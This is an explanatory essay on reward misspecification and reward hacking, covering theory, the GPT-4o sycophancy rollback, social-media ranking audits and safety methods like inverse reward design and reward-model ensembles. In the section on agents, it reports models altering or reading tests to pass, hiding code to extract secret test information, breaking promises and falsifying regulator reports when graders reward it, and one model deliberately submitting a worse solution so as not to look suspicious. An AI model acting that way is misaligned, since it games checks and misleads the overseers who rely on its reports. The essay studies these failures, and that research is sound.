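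The second result concerns a continuous world, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Researchers test the proxy on randomly drawn states and require it to be within some tolerance of the true value in all but a small fraction of cases. However small they make the tolerance and the fraction, a catastrophic proxy can still pass. Cross and colleagues construct one by taking the true values and adding a very thin spike at the worst state, so that this state gets the highest value. If the spike covers a billionth of the test distribution, it adds at most a billionth to the average error.

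Cross and colleagues acknowledge that spikes like this are unnatural. Like their theorem about tradeoff proxies, these results don't show how likely training is to produce a catastrophic proxy. Machine learning tends to favour simple functions, and adding a spike to the true value function seems to make it less simple. But simplicity depends on the choice of language, so estimating the probability would require further assumptions about the training process.

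### How much information a safe proxy needs

Designers might try to eliminate the errors by giving the machine more information about what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* sets a lower limit on how much information this requires. The result applies to objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on how the machine brings them about. It assumes that the machine knows its environment and chooses the policy that scores highest on its proxy.

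The limit depends on two levels of performance. The first is the best that a policy could do if it were chosen without any information about the environment or people's values. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is how well people fare when a highly capable machine pursues an arbitrary goal. This is assumed to be much worse, because the machine rearranges the world to suit a goal that has nothing to do with people. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two levels.

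The theorem states that a proxy can keep average performance at or above the threshold only if

bits of information about the true reward ≥ (1/p) × D

The number *p* measures attainability. In each environment a capable machine might be in, there is a highest probability with which it could bring about a given outcome. Averaging these probabilities over the environments gives one number for each outcome, and *p* is the largest of them. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that grows with the gap between the safety threshold and what an arbitrary goal would achieve. It roughly reflects how many bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome.

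The two numbers multiply because the machine may be unable to bring about any given safe outcome, so it needs a list of others to fall back on. If each outcome is attainable in one environment out of a million, the list needs about a million entries. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal would achieve about 0.001. Then D is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the designer has to supply at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, about the size of a novel in plain text. If *p* is one in a trillion, the minimum is 500 gigabytes.

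The paper's main example is an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts happen because safety systems shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them and modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. Designers could correct this objective once they saw the problem, but they couldn't list every such failure in advance. An outcome here is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. The paper suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the agent might need millions or billions of them.

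The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a ten-hour blackout is bad would reveal nothing about an eleven-hour blackout. Human values plainly don't work this way, so the theorem may greatly overstate how much information is needed.

A second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into independent groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward. A machine that learns the reward for one blackout therefore learns it for every blackout in the same group. The formula stays the same, except that *p* now measures how reliably a machine can reach some outcome in a group.

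Grouping outcomes could greatly lower the minimum. If one group contained every future in which the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt, and a capable machine could almost always reach some member of it, *p* would be close to 1 and the minimum would fall to about 4 bits. The paper argues that grouping is unlikely to help so much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments, so if one member of a group is out of reach, the others will be too. That is reasonable for near-identical histories but much less so for broad groups, whose members can be reached in many different ways. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on safe outcomes not falling into a few broad kinds that a machine can recognise and reliably bring about. Even if the minimum were only 4 bits, a proxy that met it would not necessarily be safe.

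### Rewarding means as if they were ends

The spikes and the count of bits don't identify which errors training is likely to produce. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines one that arises easily. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health but an assistant concludes that she likes them better, it will cook more vegetables instead of looking for a healthier ice cream.

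To find out how much harm this mistake can do, they built a world with three states. The machine spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can move to the goal, which has a large reward, and then it returns to the common state.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1% of the time. A machine that keeps moving completes a round in 102 steps on average and earns about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 instead of −1, because that state leads to the goal. A machine then earns about 1.03 per step under the proxy if it keeps moving, and 5 if it stops in the intermediate state. A machine that optimises the proxy therefore stays there forever,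 and people get −1 per step, the worst average possible in this world. Any proxy reward above about 1 for the intermediate state would have the same effect.

Marklund and colleagues proved that mixing even a small fixed share of a state's future prospects into its reward leads to this outcome if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. In the example of the walk to work, the bonus for arriving at the bakery was harmless because leaving brought an equal penalty, whereas this machine receives a bonus at every step and no penalty ever offsets it.

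The usual method of training reward models can lead to this mistake because it assumes that people compare two clips only by the rewards within them, when they also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues studied the case where people judge single steps by both and the comparisons link all the states. They proved that with unlimited data the learned reward equals the state's long-term prospects, up to a constant, so more comparisons of the same kind would not correct the error.

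They cite an earlier experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A program trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose patients practise resisting their compulsions for gradually longer periods. If the proxy rewards each short success and cured patients stop coming, the therapist scores best by repeating the short exercises and never finishing the treatment. A provider who noticed could correct this, but the next intermediate goal might need another correction.

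### How far smooth generalisation and limited search help

An optimist can reply that real reward models don't have arbitrary spikes, and that real systems don't search without limit. The railway example supports the first point. Suppose a machine has learned the values of the three safe settings and has to estimate the fourth. Turning train 2 lowers the value by 0.2 and turning train 1 lowers it by 0.5, so the simplest estimate for turning both is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The true value is 0, but this inaccurate proxy still ranks the crash last, so the machine avoids it.

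The machine can also go wrong without any spike. If the values are instead 0.4 for going straight, 0.6 for turning only train 2 and 0.7 for turning only train 1, the same simple estimate for turning both is 0.9, and the machine chooses the crash. Smooth generalisation works when people's values follow the trend in the training data, but it fails when two things that are good separately are disastrous together. Designers can collect data on the combinations they think of, but an optimiser may find others.

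The evidence on reward models supports the optimist to some extent. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested had no obvious enormous errors, and the failures in *Montezuma's Revenge* came from an ordinary mistake about human judgement that a better method might correct. But that mistake was systematic, and a smoothly generalising reward model would reproduce such a mistake everywhere. Smoothness makes freak errors less likely but offers little protection against errors already in the training signal.

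The second point, about limited search, is correct but incomplete. In the example with answers A, B and C, four samples were better than one, so the imperfect proxy was worth using. But to choose four, the designer would have to know how often C appears or keep checking quality without relying on the proxy. A limit that is safe for one model may also be too loose for its successor, which might produce C more often or find it through deliberate search.

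Many AI systems stop learning before release, and after that nothing explicitly maximises the proxy. This may make them safer than the theorems suggest, but they may also have learned habits in training that amount to pursuing the proxy anyway. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* leaves the question of when such systems are safe to future work.

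## What has been measured in trained systems

To find out whether optimising a proxy does harm, researchers need a second measure that the system isn't optimising. In a game, common sense can serve as that measure. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game. Most people would assume the aim is to finish quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way. Meigs reports in Commentary that it outscored human players by 20%.

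Google DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's points as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. The boat lost no points by moving on, so it could gain more by going in circles. Anyone watching could see the mistake, and it harmed nobody.

### A gold reward that rises and then falls

For language models, the second measure is expensive because people have to read the answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human raters with a large reward model, whose score they called the gold reward. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised language models against these proxies, using best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning.

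The proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original, these formulas fit the gold reward well:

best-of-*n*: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The number α describes how fast the answers improve at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the benefit of further optimisation. Under the best-of-*n* formula, the gold reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Because *d* grows slowly with the number of samples, the decline can take many more samples than the rise. If the gold reward peaked at 32 samples, it would take about 60,000 to undo all the improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted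 the results for up to 60,000.

Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons generally led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one hardly changed the distance at which the gold reward peaked. This is some evidence against the idea that bigger models exploit a proxy sooner, but it comes from only two sizes, and these models could only write answers and had no tools to tamper with anything.

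The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold reward was itself a model. The experiment measured how far a proxy departs from the gold model but, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, not how far either departs from what people want. If both models overrate confident answers, the gold reward can keep rising while the answers get worse.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, instead trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions with known answers. The reward was based on citations, legal jargon and response length, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. This proxy reward rose throughout training, but the share of 320 test questions that the model answered correctly fell from 50% to 7.2%.

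Nearly all of that drop came from missing answers. The model gave a properly formatted answer to 90% of the questions before training and to 11% afterwards. It could write at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and had to put its answer last, so its longer responses hit the limit before reaching the answer. Sahoo and Shenk did not test whether a higher limit would have restored the answers.

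The size of the harm also depends on how missing answers are scored. If a right answer counts as 1, a wrong one as −1 and a missing one as 0, the average falls only from 0.10 to 0.03, because the model had been doing little better than guessing. For a client who needs an answer, the first measure is probably more relevant. Sahoo and Shenk chose a proxy that they expected to fail, so their result doesn't show how often ordinary reward models fail.

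In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of later work, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that rewards from human judgements, other AI systems and automatic checks all share the same underlying problem, which is that the evaluator compresses what people want into a much simpler signal. An automatic check on the final answer gives the same reward for sound reasoning as for a lucky guess with an invented justification, even though automatic checks seem the most trustworthy of the three.

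### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the weight of each signal affects the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the new signal and the other changes in the update together weakened its primary reward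 signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

The older signal was still there, so the problem looks more like wrong weights than a missing attribute. In its first statement, OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Someone whose plan to quit a job is praised enthusiastically may press thumbs-up straight away, but find out only months later whether the plan deserved it.

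Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users given the new model in an A/B test, which compares versions across different users, seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, by which of two answers people prefer, and by how much they use the product. Those measures have much the same bias as the new training signal. OpenAI could use them to confirm that users liked the model, but not that it was good for them. The second measure was the impression of a few expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it released the update on the basis of the evaluations and A/B test despite the testers' concerns.

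OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

The case is useful evidence about proxies because it was a real failure. Nobody designed the reward to fail, and the people who chose it had strong reasons to get it right. The case is much weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Isolating the effect of the thumbs signal would require training the same model without it and comparing the two, but OpenAI did not report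 such a comparison. It also did not estimate how many people took bad advice during those few days.

### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) made a better comparison in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, which studied Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023. Around that time, the algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would repost a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes.

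The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants went through all of these tweets in random order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

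The chronological tweets served as a baseline for what people had chosen by following certain accounts. Without them, an angry timeline might only mean that someone follows angry people. The table gives the difference between the two timelines in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings normally vary:

| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
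| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, so engagement was a usable proxy for what they wanted. For political tweets, however, the algorithm did worse than a chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so the company was succeeding at what it measured. A single average over all tweets would have hidden the failure on political ones.

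As a possible fix, Milli and colleagues also tested a timeline made up of the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty. This timeline was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. What people say they want is also a proxy, and it leaves out something important to anyone who thinks citizens should hear from their opponents. With so few tweets to choose from, the researchers could not test whether people would welcome more civil tweets from the other side.

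The audit covered a single moment, so it cannot show that the algorithm had a lasting effect on anyone's opinions. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility over periods of up to three months. The audit's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Because the audit compared one algorithm with a chronological feed, it could not show at what point stronger optimisation began to make things worse.

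Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the same site after Twitter had become X. In September and October 2024, they collected the feeds of 715 Americans and asked them about their basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. They used a language model to identify which of these values each post expressed. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated with users' own at −0.15. The figure was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

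Replies may explain part of the mismatch. The posts that people liked or reposted usually fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply because they disagree. An algorithm that counts a reply as a sign of interest therefore has the wrong model of how people choose, and it shows them more posts to argue with. According to Twitter's published code, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

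Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. Stated values are also not quite the same as wishes about a feed, since a person who cares most about kindness might still want to read about crime. Participants in the earlier audit answered questions about the tweets themselves, so their answers are more direct evidence that the algorithm showed people things they did not want.

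### Agents that can recognise their own cheating

Unlike a ranking algorithm or a boat in a computer game, current language models can describe how their behaviour is not what was intended, yet some still behave that way. Developers often train these models to write software by rewarding programs that pass automatic tests. A model can earn that reward by writing a correct program, but it may also find a way to alter the tests or look up the expected result.

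METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how often models cheat on tasks in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts, or 30%. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087, or 0.7%. o3 could usually read the scoring code in the first set but not in the second, which probably accounts for much of the difference. One RE-Bench task was to make a language model training script run faster without changing its result. o3 cheated in all 21 attempts at that task, and these make up more than half of the 39 cases.

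When METR asked o3 whether this kind of behaviour matched what the user intended, it answered no all ten times. In other tests, it often cheated even when instructed not to. The model could evidently identify what users intended but did not act on it.

The problem has continued in models released after o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The paper also cites an April 2026 case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone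 checks".

Counts like METR's show that models exploit their tests, and roughly how often in a given setting, but not why. A model that marks difficult tests as "skip" may have learned a single trick that worked in training. In that case the error is in the proxy, and developers can remove it by not rewarding skipped tests. Or the model may have learned a more general strategy of working out what the grader will approve of and doing that, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model would pass the corrected test honestly, but would keep looking for whatever the next grader rewards.

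### Which side a model takes

A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished the two by changing models' beliefs about the grader.

The experiment trains two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. The first copy's documents say that the automatic grader prefers double quotation marks in code and the company's leadership prefers single ones. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. None of the documents describe how an AI model behaves, so there is no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then write code. If the first uses double quotation marks far more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the leadership's.

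The two authorities must disagree because, in early trials with only one authority, models tended to assume that the others shared that authority's preferences. A model trying to help its users might then have followed the grader's taste because it assumed users shared it.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different authority: the grader, the users or the leadership. The method identified the right authority in most cases, but for the model trained to please users, it pointed slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that model. Their explanation is plausible, but the method still has not passed every test of its accuracy.

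They then applied it to four saved versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against the users, the leadership or a fictional European law. The later versions differed much less from the earlier ones when the documents set two of those three against each other, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The trend towards the grader was strong in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

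Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. This is how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished |
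|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise more often than the early one in the first case, and less often in the second. Further training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader would reward. The same pattern appeared in another task, where the model could benefit by falsifying reports to a regulator.

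Even before reading any of the invented documents, the late version broke its promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task did not teach it to lie. The large change came from the other set, which led it to expect that honesty would score well.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained until they learned to cheat by editing test files. They measured how far each model's coding style shifted towards the grader's supposed preference. The shift grew from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other, although the invented documents never mentioned test files. This suggests that training on a flawed proxy can also lead a model to pursue approval, which is a different problem from the flaw itself.

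These results come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. Because the saved versions of o3 had no safety training, the percentages don't describe the model OpenAI released. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The method doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal.

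Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that doesn't depend on invented documents. Anthropic reported that a more recent model, Claude Fable 5, internally distinguishes easily exploited training environments from others, and that this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. So it had been using that representation to score well, at least in training.

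Most known failures of these kinds have been minor, and developers could correct them. The boat was in a game, most of METR's cases occurred in tests, and OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o within days. But these are the failures that somebody noticed, and flattery is easy to notice. Developers also may not correct a proxy even when they can. Social media companies earn money from the time people spend on their sites, and the second audit still found a mismatch more than a year after the first.

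Reward-seeking could be harder to correct than an ordinary flaw in a proxy. Developers usually fix a proxy by finding cases where it diverges from what they intended and adding those cases to training with the right reward. A reward-seeking model that predicts its grader well will then behave correctly in those cases and receive full reward, so training does not push it towards a different goal. Højmark and colleagues argue this but have not tested it over repeated rounds of correction.

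## Acting cautiously when the objective is uncertain

A machine that knows its objective may be wrong sounds safer than one that is sure of itself. But, as Russell concedes, uncertainty makes no difference to a machine that will learn nothing more and simply maximises expected reward. To see why, suppose it assigns a probability P(R) to each candidate reward function R. The expected reward of a policy is then

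sum over R of [P(R) × expected total of R] = expected total of [sum over R of P(R) × R]

The bracket on the right is a single reward function, the average of the candidates, so the machine behaves exactly like one that is certain of that average. A robot that considers lava equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 treats it as worth 0.

Uncertainty can still change behaviour if the machine expects to learn more, because some actions are then worth taking for the information they bring. It can also change behaviour if the machine is cautious, meaning that it gives bad possibilities more weight than their probability warrants or limits how hard it optimises. Caution works even when there is nobody to ask, but it always has a drawback, and it helps only if the machine is uncertain about the right things.

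### A written reward as evidence

Designers write reward functions with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on lawns and dirt paths but forgets about lava. Her reward function still gives lava some value, if only zero, and a robot that follows it literally may drive into the lava. A reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in every test she ran, so the missing penalty is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

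The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the better the behaviour it produces *in the training environment*. This is the noisy choice rule again, with reward functions as the options:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces in training)

Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over what the designer wants:

P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(true reward) × exp(β × true reward of that behaviour) / Z

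Z sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Without it, the robot would favour reward functions that give high reward to all behaviour.

Suppose Alice's proxy sends the robot round a lawn, and the only other proxy she considered sends it across. The robot starts with even odds on whether she minds it crossing the grass. If she does, going round is worth 1 more to her than going across, and if she doesn't, it is worth 1 less. With β at 1, she would write this proxy 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second, so the robot becomes 73% confident that she minds. Lava never appears in training, so its value doesn't affect how likely Alice was to write this proxy. If the robot began with even odds on lava being good or bad, it still has even odds.

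Calculating Z exactly requires working out how the robot would behave under every possible proxy. One of the paper's shortcuts is to have the robot plan with Alice's proxy in the training environment, treat the resulting behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and run maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on those demonstrations.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in Lavaland, a simulated grid of terrain. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, with the same ratio of dirt to grass. They measured how often the robot entered lava. In one version, the robot had two sensors whose readings matched throughout training, but in the test, lava produced the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. A robot that took its reward function literally could mistake the lava for its goal.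 The robot using inverse reward design inferred that Alice's reward might depend on either sensor, and headed for the target indicated by both.

In the hardest version of the experiment, the robot had no feature that directly indicated lava. Instead, it observed 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer's proxy reward was a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, so the score it gave lava was arbitrary. A robot that combined inverse reward design with cautious planning still entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally. Both robots did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target.

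These results depend on the true reward being one of the robot's candidates, which were all weighted sums of its features. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighting of the three colours would match what Alice wants. The results also come from simulated designers who made random errors, so they may not hold for a real designer who always underrates the same danger.

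### Planning for the worst case

The robot in Lavaland drew a sample of reward functions from its distribution and looked for the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Averaging the reward functions would have discarded the uncertainty that this inference preserves. Suppose crossing lava is equally likely to give a reward of +1 or −1, and a detour gives −0.2. A robot that averages would cross, because the average reward for crossing is 0. The cautious robot would take the detour, because crossing could give −1.

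Once a possibility is in the sample, this rule ignores how probable it is. If lava had only a 1% chance of being harmful, a sample of ten reward functions would miss the danger 90% of the time, and the robot would cross. A sample of 500 would almost certainly include the danger, and the robot would take the detour just as it would if the chance of harm were 50%. The sample size therefore determines how cautious the robot is.

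There is a deeper difficulty with zero. Adding a constant to the value of every option doesn't change which option anyone prefers, and it doesn't affect a machine that maximises the average. But it can reverse the choice of a machine that plans for the worst. The table describes the same two hypotheses about lava in two ways, first measuring value from standing still and then from crossing:

| | Crossing | Detour |
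|---|---|---|
| **Standing still counts as 0** | | |
| If lava is good | +1 | −0.2 |
| If lava is bad | −1 | −0.2 |
| Worst case | −1 | −0.2 |
| **Crossing counts as 0** | | |
| If lava is good | 0 | −1.2 |
| If lava is bad | 0 | +0.8 |
| Worst case | 0 | −1.2 |

The preferences under each hypothesis are the same in both halves, and the detour is 0.2 worse on average in both. Yet the cautious robot takes the detour in the upper half and drives into the lava in the lower half, because in the lower half it compares every option with crossing, and the detour might turn out to be worse than crossing.

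Someone therefore has to decide what counts as the safe default. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried setting the value of the starting position to zero, which makes a very uncertain robot tend to stay where it is. They also tried using the average behaviour from training as the zero point, which makes the robot fall back on that behaviour. The second choice worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps usually had a route much like those in training. They expected the right choice to vary from case to case. Staying put, for example, would be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

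This kind of caution also makes a robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. If an unfamiliar object is equally likely to be worth 100 or −1, approaching it is worth 49.5 on average, but a worst-case planner would accept a loss of 0.2 to avoid it.

One alternative is to take the average reward and subtract a penalty proportional to the variance, which measures how widely the possible values spread. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, implemented both this rule and a worst-case rule. The penalty depends on the probabilities, but it counts the chance of an unexpectedly good outcome as a risk. With lava at +1 or −1, the variance is 1, so any penalty above 0.2 per unit of variance makes the robot go round it. The pot of gold has a variance of about 2,550, so a penalty of just 0.02 per unit makes the robot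 avoid it.

### Learning about second-best behaviour

Alice's reward function shows which option she thinks is best in training, but little about how she ranks the others. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. At first she tells the program only to minimise the price, and it picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, and it picks the $7 nonstop daytime flight she wanted. She never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, and the next time, the program buys one because it is cheaper.

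In their method, the program presents a small set of reward functions and asks which would produce the best behaviour in training. For instance, it might offer one that picks an overnight flight at $6 and one that picks a daytime flight at $8. Neither is the flight Alice wants most, but choosing the second shows that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight. The program selects the questions that should reduce its uncertainty most.

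In simulations, as few as five questions, each offering a small set of randomly chosen reward functions, led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing the questions deliberately helped further. After the questions, Mindermann and colleagues had the program maximise the average of the remaining candidate reward functions, so the improvement came from learning rather than caution.

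The machine can't learn how Alice feels about something by asking her about a training environment that doesn't contain it. Liampas had the machine collect batches of new environments as it met them and ask about those, planning cautiously in the meantime. In simulated grids, the machine adapted quickly to features that had been missing at the start. Combining the two methods makes sense because caution matters most before Alice answers, and the machine can go after more of the pots of gold once it has identified them.

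### Ensembles of reward models

A reward model for a language model has far too many parameters for an exact calculation of this kind. The usual substitute is an ensemble, a set of separately trained reward models. Averaging their scores is not a form of caution, but it can make the reward that the system optimises more accurate. Suppose each model's score for an answer is

score = true quality + error shared by all the models + the model's own error

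If the models' individual errors are independent, averaging 16 models cuts the typical size of their contribution to the average's error to a quarter. Averaging does not reduce the error all the models share, however many there are.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proved a general version. As the ensemble grows, a system optimised against its average performs increasingly like one optimised against the average of all the reward models that the training process could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* models. If the average of all possible models equals the true reward, a large ensemble solves the problem. But if the training process tends to produce models that overrate confident answers, the system ends up optimising confidence.

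Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used ensembles of reward models both to train language models and to choose among their answers. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and better still when their members had been pretrained separately from different random starting points, rather than copied from one pretrained network and varied only in the final stage of training. But some kinds of reward hacking survived even in the more varied ensembles, because every member made similar errors. Separate pretraining can't remove a mistake that human raters made in the comparisons all the models learn from.

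Developers can make an ensemble cautious by using its lowest score, or by subtracting a penalty when the models disagree. Either method discourages answers that only some of the models overrate, but not answers that all of them overrate by the same amount, since even the lowest score is then too high and there is no disagreement to penalise. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows mathematically that disagreement reveals only the errors specific to each model, which are also the errors that averaging cancels. Errors that all the models share are dangerous when they favour some answers over others, but harmless when they raise the score of every answer to a question equally, because that doesn't change which answer scores highest.

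Ensembles also take more computation to train and run. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less, such as one network with several scoring heads, or a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. However, members that share most of a network probably have more errors in common.

Bayesian reward models keep a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a handful of estimates. *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025) describes a method that trains a network to summarise a video as a short list of numbers, then applies Bayes' rule to reward functions of those numbers. This takes a few minutes, where earlier Bayesian methods would have taken days. Brown's group used the resulting distribution to detect reward hacking and to train systems that hedge across several plausible reward functions. However, the distribution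 covers only reward functions that depend on the summary. If the summary omits something people care about, none of these functions can account for it, so the distribution gives the system no reason to be cautious about it.

### Preparing for every reward that resembles the proxy

Another approach considers every reward function that is similar enough to the proxy, whether or not any training run would produce it. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start from a reference policy, an existing way of doing the task. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of *r* over the situations and actions that arise under it, but assume nothing about how the two compare elsewhere. The machine then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward across all reward functions consistent with that correlation.

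The worst case has an exact formula. Let G be how much a new policy raises the proxy reward, in standard deviations of the proxy under the reference policy. Then, measured in the same way,

true improvement ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

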